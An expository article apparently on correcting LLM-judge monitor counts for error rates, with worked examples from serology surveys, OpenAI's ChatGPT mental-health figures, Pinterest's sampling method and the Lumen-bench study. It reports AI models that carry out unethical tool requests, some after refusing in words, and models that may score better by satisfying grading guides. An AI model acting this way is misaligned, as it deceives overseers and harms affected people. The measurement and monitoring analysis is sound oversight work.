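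Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often notices the defects and the system then discards the information. The system clearly does discard the judge's notes, but it is doubtful that the judge often notices defects, because nobody checked whether the 125 notes were correct. In a separate exercise, two people labelled 80 of the test conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), whereas the judge had written notes on 57% of its conversations. Unless both people missed many defects, most of the notes were false alarms. The same system could have reported a defect rate of 0% or 57%, depending on which output someone counted.

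The human reviewers also looked for *patterns*, problems that recur across conversations. For example, a customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and then says to confirm the order, but the agent has lost track of which order the customer means. In one batch, people found nine patterns and the automated system had recorded two, or 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). Pooled over all batches, the figure was about 18%, the "one in five" in the paper's title. For the batch with 23 defects, where the system recorded no failures, the interval for sensitivity is 0% to 14%. Zhang and colleagues use these figures only as a rough guide, because the first two count patterns and the last counts individual defects.

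They also expect the judge to do better on conversations with real customers, because their program favoured difficult ones in which a mistake develops over several messages. The judge is worst at catching those mistakes. However, a single analyst identified the 23 defects and may have missed others. In seven out of eight disagreements between the two labellers, one of them had overlooked a real defect.

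### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published their correction for medical screening tests. It starts from the share of all cases that a monitor flags, which is also the bottom line of Bayes' rule for alarms:

apparent prevalence = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true prevalence gives:

apparent prevalence = true prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

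Solving for the true prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the share of cases flagged minus the false-positive rate. The denominator is the rate at which the monitor flags true cases minus the false-positive rate. If the denominator is zero, the alarms contain no information and the formula is undefined.

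The correction can be large when a monitor misses many cases. Zhang and colleagues consider a hypothetical gate that fails 10% of conversations. If its sensitivity were between 18% and 22% and its specificity between 95% and 100%, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. They stress that this is an illustration, because they never measured specificity and took the sensitivity from patterns rather than single conversations.

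The formula fails when the judge reports a rate of zero. The numerator becomes specificity minus one, which can't be positive, so the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity. If the ordering agent's gate flags no conversations, defective or sound, its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%, and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

When a gate fails no conversations, we can still put an upper limit on the true defect rate if the gate's sensitivity is known and above zero. If it fails none of 100 conversations, the long-run rate at which it fails them could still be as high as 3.7%. With a sensitivity known to be 20%, the true defect rate could then be at most about 18.5%. Zhang and colleagues say that such a gate can't limit the true rate without separate human data. This is too strong in general but right for their gate, because its measured sensitivity is compatible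 with zero.

Rare behaviour causes trouble even when the judge does raise alarms. Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity flags 0.5% of cases:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63% |
| 99.9% | 0.50% |
| 99.5% | 0% |
| 99.4% | −0.13% |

If the judge's specificity were 99.5%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. At 99.4%, false alarms alone would be expected to produce more flags than were observed, so the formula would give a negative rate, which is impossible.

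An error in the sensitivity is less serious. If the specificity is 99.9% and the sensitivity is really 40%, the corrected rate doubles to 1.0%, but no value of the sensitivity can reduce it to zero.

Few developers could tell which of the middle rows of the table describes their judge. A judge that wrongly flags 1 of 1,000 harmless test cases has an estimated specificity of 99.9%, but the result is also compatible with a false-positive rate of about 0.56%, so the behaviour might occur in one case in 200 or not at all.

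*Assessment of population infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Ontario, Canada* estimated that 0.5% of people had coronavirus antibodies in the spring of 2020, assuming the test's specificity was 100%. Lowering the assumed specificity to 99.6% reduced the estimate to 0.08%. The second calculation also assumed a slightly higher sensitivity, but this accounts for very little of the drop.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

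This problem became a public controversy after a survey in California. In early April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the volunteers and the county's population, they reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected. This implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as reported cases, which would mean that the virus killed at most 0.2% of those it infected. Earlier estimates of this fatality rate, from areas with outbreaks, ranged from 0.5% to 1%.

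The test's specificity was measured on 401 samples known to be negative, 2 of which tested positive. That rate would produce about 17 false positives among 3,330 people. But the result is also compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 1.8%, and a rate of 1.5% is enough to produce all 50 positive results.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the data. Their method treats the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as unknowns between 0 and 1, so it never produces a negative prevalence. It gives more weight to combinations that fit both the survey results and the test's validation data (399 correct negatives, and 103 positives among 122 samples known to be positive). The 95% interval for the prevalence ran from 0% to 1.8%.

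By then the survey team had revised its estimate, using 13 studies of the test's specificity and 3 of its sensitivity. It had assumed that the error rates were the same in every study and arrived at an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%, before adjusting for who had volunteered. Gelman and Carpenter objected that the 13 results differed too much for the specificity to be the same in every study. They let the error rates vary between studies and estimated the size of that variation.

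At first this widened the interval to between 0% and 16%, even though only 1.5% of people had tested positive, because three studies give very little information about how low the sensitivity might be in a fourth. Adding the assumption that error rates don't vary wildly between studies narrowed it to between 0.1% and 2.1%. That assumption is reasonable, but the narrower interval depends heavily on it.

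The uncertainty is just as large for an individual result. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* found that the predictive values in the Santa Clara study covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

This shows that the survey couldn't support the claim of widespread unreported infection, not that the infection rate was low. Gelman and Carpenter's central estimate was still 1.6%. A developer who monitors an AI system has the same problem with specificity but, unlike the survey team, can sample its own traffic at random instead of depending on volunteers.

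### Putting the error rates into the interval

The usual interval for a flagged share reflects only the number of cases the judge scored. For a company that scores millions of conversations, this interval is tiny and almost meaningless. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to LLM judges and add the uncertainty in the error rates. They estimate those rates from a calibration set labelled by people. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

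variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + π² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the share of cases flagged, n the number of cases scored, π the corrected rate, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. The calibration set contains m₀ harmless cases and m₁ true cases of the behaviour.

The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty from the scored traffic, the specificity and the sensitivity. When the behaviour is rare, π² is tiny, so uncertainty about the sensitivity hardly matters. But (1 − π)² is close to one, so it barely reduces the uncertainty from the specificity.

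Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments to each count, because the plain formula is unreliable with few errors. Applied to the judge that flags 0.5% of a million cases, with a measured sensitivity of 80% and a measured specificity of 99.9%, their method gives these intervals:

| Harmless cases in calibration set | True cases in calibration set | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
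| 1,000 | 100 | 0.03% to 0.73% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.72% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.40% to 0.59% |

Labelling 9,000 more harmless cases shrinks the interval to about a quarter of its width, while finding 900 more true cases, which could take months, barely changes it. The paper's rule for dividing a fixed labelling budget gives about 14 harmless cases for every true one in this example. The rule needs rough error rates from a small pilot study, but the suggested pilot of ten cases of each kind is far too small to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

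In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, and the usual interval almost never did. But the lowest nonzero rate they simulated was 5%, so there is less evidence that the method works at 0.5%.

Correcting the judge's rate isn't always worthwhile. If people have to label a random sample of cases anyway, they could estimate the rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two chatbot answers. For all seven judges they tested, using only the human labels gave the smaller variance. Under the formula used in that comparison, at a true rate of 0.5%, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity helps about as much as having 1.8 times as many human labels. If the specificity is 99.5%, the corrected estimate is worse than the one from human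 labels alone.

### Combining the judge with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the traffic that the judge has scored, and the analyst calculates how far the judge overcounts or undercounts on that sample. The analyst then subtracts the error from the judge's rate on the rest of the traffic:

estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled cases − (judge's rate on labelled cases − human rate on labelled cases)

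Suppose the judge flags 0.5% of a million cases. People label another 10,000 and find the behaviour in 50 of them, or 0.5%. The judge flags 60 of the same 10,000, or 0.6%, so it overcounts by 0.1 percentage points. Subtracting that from the judge's rate on the million cases gives an estimate of 0.4%.

This version trusts the judge too much if the judge is poor. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adds only part of the judge's information:

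estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled cases − judge's rate on labelled cases)

The two formulas are the same when the weight λ is 1, and the judge has no influence on the estimate when λ is 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the value of λ that minimises the variance. When unlabelled cases far outnumber labelled ones, this value is the share of flagged cases that show the behaviour minus the share of unflagged cases that do. For rare behaviour, that is almost exactly the judge's precision.

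If 48 of the judge's 60 flags in the example were correct, λ would be about 0.8 and the estimate 0.42%. The margin of error would be about ±0.07 percentage points, half the ±0.14 points from the human labels alone. For a judge with a precision of 1%, λ would be about 0.01, and using the judge would make almost no difference.

Chen and colleagues prove that even the plain version has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena data, using 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of chatbots. The 90% intervals for the share of users who preferred one chatbot were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. None of their experiments involved a rate below 10%.

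The proof assumes that people label a random sample of cases. Developers seldom calibrate a monitor for rare behaviour on a random sample, because it contains so few true cases. They usually put together a set with many more. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is then biased, while the Rogan-Gladen correction is not, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

The bias can be very large for rare behaviour. For example, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags about 40% of a calibration set that is half true cases and half harmless ones, so it appears to undercount by 10 percentage points. An analyst who adds those 10 points to a flagged share of 0.5% gets an estimate of over 10%, about 20 times the true rate.

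The choice between the methods therefore depends mainly on how the developer collected the labels. PPI++ is better when the labels come from a random sample of the traffic being measured. Rogan-Gladen is safer with an enriched calibration set, but the judge's error rates on that set must also hold in the new traffic. Both methods need trustworthy labels, which are hard to get for internal events such as deception.

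### One calibration set for two models

If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, a developer using the Rogan-Gladen correction can measure them once and reuse them for the next model without new human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the error rates differ between models.

He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Sensitivity here is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 percentage points for Gemma.

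Fiedler then estimated the gap using error rates measured only on Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, it put Gemma 22 points behind. Both intervals excluded zero, so a reader could not have told from them that the ranking was reversed.

The arithmetic is simple. When two models share the same error rates, the specificity cancels out of the difference, which leaves:

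difference in corrected rates = difference in the judge's rates / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Mistral Large accepted 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's, a gap of about 13 points in the wrong direction. For Qwen, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38. Dividing the gap by this made it 2.6 times as large, still in the wrong direction.

The original gap was wrong because Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The other judge also accepted 74.6% of Gemma's, so the lower rate probably comes from how Gemma writes out its reasoning.

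Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with labels from both models correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points, and its interval excluded the true gap of 4.8 points.

When misbehaviour is rare, a much smaller difference in error rates can cause the same reversal. Suppose model A misbehaves in 0.4% of cases and model B in 0.5%. The judge catches 80% of the true cases for both, but it wrongly flags 0.3% of A's harmless cases and 0.1% of B's, perhaps because A writes more about security. It therefore flags 0.62% of A's cases and 0.50% of B's. Correcting both figures with B's error rates gives 0.65% for A and 0.50% for B, so A looks worse even though it misbehaves less often.

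Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity plus specificity minus one for each model and reporting the difference between the models. This gave a clear warning for the biology questions, but it would not help with models A and B, whose values are 0.797 and 0.799. A developer who studies rare behaviour should compare the false-positive rates directly.

Even in Fiedler's own setting, the shared correction could mislead after a reassuring check. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in judge quality was not statistically significant. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

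### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Many teams have people check only the cases the judge flags. This measures precision efficiently, but it can't measure sensitivity, because the reviewers never see the cases the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 5,000 of a million cases and reviewers confirm 4,000 of them. Precision is 80%, and the behaviour occurred in at least 0.4% of cases. If the judge missed another 1,000 cases of the behaviour, its sensitivity is 80% and the true rate is 0.5%. If it missed 36,000, its sensitivity is 10% and the true rate is 4%.

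The reviewed cases don't work as a calibration set because the judge flagged every one of them. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate therefore both appear to be 100%, which makes the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula zero. Prediction-powered inference gives an impossible negative rate. The judge overcounts by 20 percentage points among the flagged cases, and subtracting that from its overall rate of 0.5% gives −19.5%.

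A judge's blind spots can also persist for as long as people read only the conversations it flags. The ordering agent's judge kept a ledger of conversations it had scored as failures. Its 74 entries were sorted under the only labels available, which were brand voice, intent and personalisation. Half of the 30 patterns that people eventually confirmed concerned things the ledger had no label for, such as the contents of the cart, allergies and order confirmation.

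Reviewing flagged cases is still useful for estimating prevalence, provided the team combines it with a separate estimate of sensitivity. When the behaviour is rare, nearly all traffic is harmless, so the 1,000 false alarms in the example imply a false-positive rate of about 0.1% however many true cases the judge missed. The team can then skip the uncertain subtraction and use:

true prevalence = apparent prevalence × precision / sensitivity

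If the judge flags 0.5% of cases, with 80% precision and 80% sensitivity, the corrected rate is again 0.5%. It can't be negative, because people have removed the false alarms one by one.

Reviewers looking for missed cases can sample a smaller share of unflagged traffic than of flagged cases if they weight the results to compensate. The same issue arises in OpenAI's estimate of mental health emergencies in ChatGPT.

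### Error rates on new traffic

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates on true cases and on harmless cases are the same wherever the cases come from, because the judge and its prompt don't change. But error rates can also depend on the cases. At the same threshold, Google's highest-score probe wrongly flagged very few short prompts but most long ones. Gelman and Carpenter found that even a laboratory blood test's specificity varied from study to study.

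A corrected rate can rise when behaviour hasn't changed, because the judge's error rates can change. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.5% and the judge's sensitivity at 80%, but users start asking a new kind of question and the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The flagged share then rises from 0.50% to 0.60%. An analyst who still uses the old error rates will report a true rate of 0.62%, an apparent increase of a quarter. This looks more believable than a rise in raw alarms because the analyst has already adjusted the figure for the judge's errors.

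Regular review of flagged cases would catch this error, since the number of false alarms would double. A change in sensitivity is harder to notice. If a new model misbehaves in ways the judge rarely recognises, both the flagged share and the number of confirmed cases fall, just as they would if the model behaved better. Lee and colleagues suggest that error rates could depend on features such as the length of a response. A developer can apply this idea by measuring error rates separately for each kind of traffic, though each kind then needs its own labelled cases. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even 10,000 harmless cases of each kind would produce only about ten false alarms.

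## OpenAI's estimate of mental health emergencies in ChatGPT

Few companies publish estimates of how often rare events occur in their live traffic. OpenAI published one on 27 October 2025, reporting that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It did not publish the error rates of the monitor behind this figure, so outsiders can't apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. Journalists still converted the company's percentages into numbers of people.

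OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports both how many users show signs of a mental health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and how often the model replies badly when they do.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
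| Fall in undesired replies, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies on a hard automated test, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

The live-traffic and automated results compare the October version of GPT-5 with the August version, but the clinicians compared the October version with an older model, GPT-4o. For suicide, the 0.15% is the share of users with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", while the 0.05% is the share of messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Some users appear in more than one column.

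OpenAI also reported how often clinicians agreed about whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for judging whether a user shows signs of psychosis, so the agreement rate can't be used to assess the accuracy of the 0.07% estimate. Even for the replies, the agreement is modest. If each clinician erred independently and equally often in both directions, each would have been wrong about 13% to 18% of the time.

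OpenAI called its prevalence figures the result of an initial analysis, warned that small differences in measurement can change them significantly because the conversations are so rare, and said that future figures may not be comparable. It explained in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of cases, as in screening for a rare disease. It didn't say there how many it accepts, or whether it removed them before calculating the 0.07%.

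There are many hard negatives for such a monitor, such as a novelist writing a suicidal character or a nurse asking about a patient's plan to die. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that tested chatbots on more than 50,000 simulated conversations in 2026, found that models still sometimes have difficulty with creative writing and role-play about suicide. A monitor built from a language model could well have the same difficulty.

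### From a share to a head count

On the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental* (2025) put the larger figure in its headline. That figure is 0.15% of 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million. IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis* wrote more cautiously that the shares "could equate to over a million people". The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* said that around 1.2 million users talk to ChatGPT about suicidal ideation each week.

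Other outlets changed what the percentages referred to. MyJoyOnline used 0.07% as the combined figure for mania, psychosis and suicidal thoughts, although OpenAI gave a separate, larger figure for suicide. Futurism reported that 2.4 million people confide in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, but 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. Somebody may have added the users who showed emotional reliance, who made up another 0.15%.

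The estimated number of people has since grown without any new measurement of prevalence. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February but no new prevalence figures. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied the old 0.15% by 900 million to get more than 1.35 million people. By September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put weekly users at more than one billion, which would raise the estimate to 1.5 million. This is a quarter higher than the original estimate from less than a year earlier, and the whole increase comes from growth in the number of users. The calculation assumes that the share stayed the same while the model and its users changed.

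The figure of 1.2 million people also looks like a direct count, although the true number depends on the monitor's error rates. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of the users who really show suicidal planning. If it never raises a false alarm, a flagged share of 0.15% means that 1.5 million of 800 million users are affected. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the users who show no such planning, the same share means that about 500,000 are affected. The published figures give no reason to prefer either estimate.

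An article from the health news site STAT, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), argues more cautiously that even if the figures are imprecise, they imply that hundreds of thousands of people in serious distress talk to a chatbot. The figures don't strictly imply this, because with the same 80% sensitivity, a false-positive rate of 0.13% of users would reduce the true number to about 200,000, and a slightly higher rate would bring it close to zero. The conclusion is still very likely true, since it requires only about one user in 4,000 to be in serious distress. But the reason to believe it is general knowledge about how common such distress is, which was available before OpenAI published its figures.

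### Users and messages

OpenAI gives each prevalence both as a share of users and as a share of messages, and a monitor can be accurate for one but not the other. Suppose a monitor checks every message and wrongly flags 0.001% of the harmless ones. If each user sends 50 messages a week, about 0.05% of users who send only harmless messages will have at least one false alarm that week. These inputs are illustrative, as OpenAI has not published its own or said whether a single flagged message is enough to count a user.

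This example applies those inputs to the published figures for psychosis and mania, and assumes that one flagged message is enough to count a user. The 800 million users send 40 billion messages, and the monitor flags 0.01% of them, or 4 million. About 400,000 of these are false alarms, so the precision for messages is 90%. But if the false alarms are independent, nearly every one falls on a different user. About 400,000 of the 560,000 flagged users would then be counted only because of a single false alarm, so the precision for users would be 29%.

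The result depends on how the false alarms cluster. If they come mostly from people who write fiction or ask about patients, and each of these people sets off 20 a week, the same 400,000 false alarms come from only 20,000 users, and precision for users would be 96%. A developer can find out how much the false alarms cluster by checking a random sample of flagged users as well as a random sample of flagged messages.

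The share of users flagged also depends on how much people write. If everybody sent 100 messages a week instead of 50, the independent false alarms would affect 0.10% of harmless users, and the flagged share would rise from 0.07% to about 0.12% even if nobody's mental health changed. Measuring over a month instead of a week would have a similar effect, and would also include people whose crisis fell in a different week.

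A company can suppress isolated false alarms by counting a user only after two flagged messages. If errors were independent, this would cut the 400,000 falsely flagged users to about 100, but it would also miss anybody who mentions a plan only once. An alert system with such a rule might also react late. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) describes how the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested a different OpenAI system, which alerts parents when a teenager discusses suicide or self-harm. The alerts often came late or not at all, and only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered any. OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. The tests used little more than a dozen accounts, too few to estimate a rate, and they don't show what rule the system uses.

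### Why a fall can be easier to measure than a level

The reported fall of 65% to 80% in undesired replies is in some ways more reliable than the prevalence figures, because some of the judge's errors cancel out when the rates before and after an update are compared. Suppose the model replies badly in 10% of emergencies before an update and 3% afterwards, a fall of 70%. A judge that catches only 60% of bad replies and never flags a good one will report rates of 6% and 1.8%, which are both too low but still give a fall of 70%.

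A constant rate of false alarms makes an improvement look smaller than it is. If the same judge also wrongly flags 2% of good replies, it will flag 7.8% of all replies before the improvement and 3.7% after, a fall of only 52%. OpenAI's figure would then understate the improvement.

The cancellation fails altogether if the judge's sensitivity changes along with the model. Suppose the updated model still replies badly in 10% of emergencies, but in a gentler tone, so the judge catches 20% of the bad replies instead of 60%. The measured rate falls from 6% to 2%, a drop of 67%, even though the model has not improved. This is a concern because OpenAI used the same detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance. A model that learns to satisfy the guides will score better even where the guides are wrong.

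A monitor has to select apparent emergencies before anyone can grade the replies, so a change in the monitor can also make the model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose the model replies badly in 20% of real emergencies and never in conversations that the monitor flagged by mistake. If 60% of the selected conversations are real emergencies, the measured failure rate is 12%. If OpenAI later widened the monitor so that only 20% were real, the measured rate would fall to 4%. OpenAI has not described how it selected conversations before and after the update.

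Evidence from outside this loop also suggests an improvement. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies, though their baseline was GPT-4o and OpenAI recruited them. Disagreement among the clinicians would also tend to shrink any measured difference between the models. Transluce found that newer models from several companies respond much better to users in obvious crisis. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. That is a good reason to want the error rates. The improvement is probably real, but its size is much less certain.

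### Scores on deliberately hard tests

The automated tests show much higher error rates than live traffic because OpenAI built them around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the August model a score of 0.273 for mental health, which means that 73% of its replies broke OpenAI's policy. The October model scored 0.926. OpenAI states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

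Multiplying the 73% by the 560,000 flagged users, which gives about 400,000, does not estimate how many people receive bad replies each week, because the test cases are not a random sample of what those users write. OpenAI makes the tests this hard so that they produce enough failures to compare two versions of a model. If a model failed on one ordinary conversation in 1,000, a test of 1,000 ordinary conversations would contain only about one failure.

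Selecting cases by past failures can also exaggerate an improvement. For example, two equally good models might each fail on a random 10% of 1,000 prompts. If a developer builds a test from the 100 prompts that the old model failed, the old model's original replies score 0%, while the new model scores about 90%. OpenAI ran the August model on the finished test, which reduces this effect because a model that failed by chance can succeed on a second attempt. But failures on the mental health test still fell by 90%, compared with 65% in live traffic.

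Later tests have the same limits. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 28.3% of the 1,215 synthetic conversations in MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released in September 2026, are emergencies. The benchmark's developers warned that its mix of topics doesn't match how often each topic comes up in ChatGPT.

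A classifier's benchmark error rates can mislead in the same way. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 100% for a method of identifying mental health conversations in HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations. These figures are consistent with a check on as few as 100 conversations, half of them about mental health. A check of that size could easily miss a false-positive rate of 2%, and at a prevalence of 0.07%, false positives at that rate would far outnumber the true cases.

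### Using risk scores only to choose what to label

A company can estimate a low prevalence without trusting its monitor's alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has done this daily for over a year to measure how much of what its users see breaks its rules. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score. Pinterest uses the score to make risky items more likely to enter the sample, but not to decide whether they break a rule. A language model labels every item in the sample, and Pinterest corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling.

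In the standard configuration, an item's chance of selection is proportional to:

number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even an item with a score of zero some chance of selection. After labelling, each item counts in inverse proportion to that chance:

prevalence = sum of (views × label / chance of selection) / sum of (views / chance of selection)

An item's label is 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The formula is the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator, which is standard in surveys.

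A small example shows how it works for conversations, if each one counts as a single view. A monitor gives 10,000 of a million conversations a high score and the other 990,000 a low one. Reviewers label 1,000 from each group, so each high-scoring conversation in the sample stands for 10 and each low-scoring one for 990. They find the behaviour in 300 of the high-scoring sample and 2 of the low-scoring one:

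prevalence = (300 × 10 + 2 × 990) / (1,000 × 10 + 1,000 × 990) = 4,980 / 1,000,000 = 0.498%

Without weighting, 15.1% of the labelled conversations show the behaviour, which is about 30 times too high as an estimate of prevalence. The monitor flags 1% of conversations, twice the estimate. If the company counted only the confirmed cases among high-scoring conversations, it would get 0.3% and miss the other 1,980 cases.

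The estimate of 1,980 cases in the low-scoring group is extrapolated from two positive labels. If the reviewers had found one positive there, the overall prevalence estimate would have been 0.40%, and with five it would have been 0.80%. The 300 positives in the high-scoring group imply between about 2,700 and 3,300 cases in that group, while the two in the low-scoring group are compatible with anything from 240 to 7,100. The low-scoring group therefore accounts for about 99% of the variance in the overall estimate.

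Spending half the labels on high-scoring conversations is therefore a mistake, even though reviewers find almost all the cases there. The best division of 2,000 labels in this example is about 190 high-scoring conversations and 1,810 low-scoring ones. The margin of error is then about 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.28 for the equal split and 0.31 for a simple random sample.

Dobi and colleagues found the same danger in simulations. Sampling in proportion to the risk score made the interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score did. Raising the score to the fourth power concentrated the sample heavily on risky items, and violations made up 20% of it. But the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a handful of low-scoring items with enormous weights dominated every estimate.

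With this method, unlike counting alarms, a worse monitor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the risk scores in their simulation, the average estimate moved by less than 0.3%, while the interval widened by up to 63%. Because the scores affect only the sampling, Pinterest's estimates also stay comparable over time when it changes its enforcement thresholds.

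Labelling errors still matter, especially among the low-scoring cases. If the labeller wrongly marks 1 harmless conversation in 1,000, the low-scoring sample will contain about one false positive, which the weighting will count as 990 cases. Pinterest tracks its labeller's error rates by having people check a random part of each sample, chosen with the same probabilities. When measured prevalence jumps, Pinterest labels the same items again and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to specialists before accepting the rise.

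OpenAI could estimate its published shares this way, but it has not said whether it does, and outsiders cannot examine its method. To estimate a share of users, it would have to sample users first and then their messages, an extension that Dobi and colleagues leave for later work. Outsiders can examine Pinterest's method, but the company keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential.

### Eighty-three human labels

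In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) show how far such reweighting can change a published figure. They gave 30 language models office tools and asked them to do plainly unethical things, such as filtering out job applicants with disabilities. An LLM judge read 16,822 cases in which a model had made a substantial tool call and found that the model carried out the harmful request in 94.76% of them. In the rest, the model had used the tool defensively, for instance to report the request, or the purpose of the call was unclear.

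One of the researchers labelled 83 of the Portuguese cases without knowing which model had produced them. The judge's four categories contributed between 13 and 25 cases each, out of proportion to their shares of all 16,822 cases, so the researchers weighted each category by that share:

| Judge's label | Share of all cases | Harmful according to the human | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
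| Complied | 86.19% | 21 of 24 | 75.4% |
| Refused in words but did it anyway | 8.57% | 17 of 21 | 6.9% |
| Used the tool defensively | 4.07% | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Unclear | 1.17% | 2 of 13 | 0.2% |

The total is 82.53%, about 12 percentage points below the judge's figure, with a 95% interval from 69.39% to 92.90%. The interval is wide because 24 labels represent 86% of the cases. One more disagreement among those 24 labels would have lowered the estimate by 3.6 points.

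The rarer behaviour, in which a model refuses in words but carries out the request, is closer to the problem of missed emergencies. The judge's labels give a rate of 8.57%, and the reweighted estimate is 12.89%. Two cases that the judge had labelled as plain compliance account for 7.2 points of that estimate, more than half. The interval runs from 4.89% to 24.08%, and even that assumes that one person's readings of Portuguese cases hold for the other four languages. Bonás and colleagues therefore present the reweighted figures as a sensitivity check and keep the judge's figures as their main result.

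### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Anthropic's researchers published more about their methods when they measured a related problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", where a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is following them. The researchers rated signs of vulnerability in the user separately from the model's behaviour.

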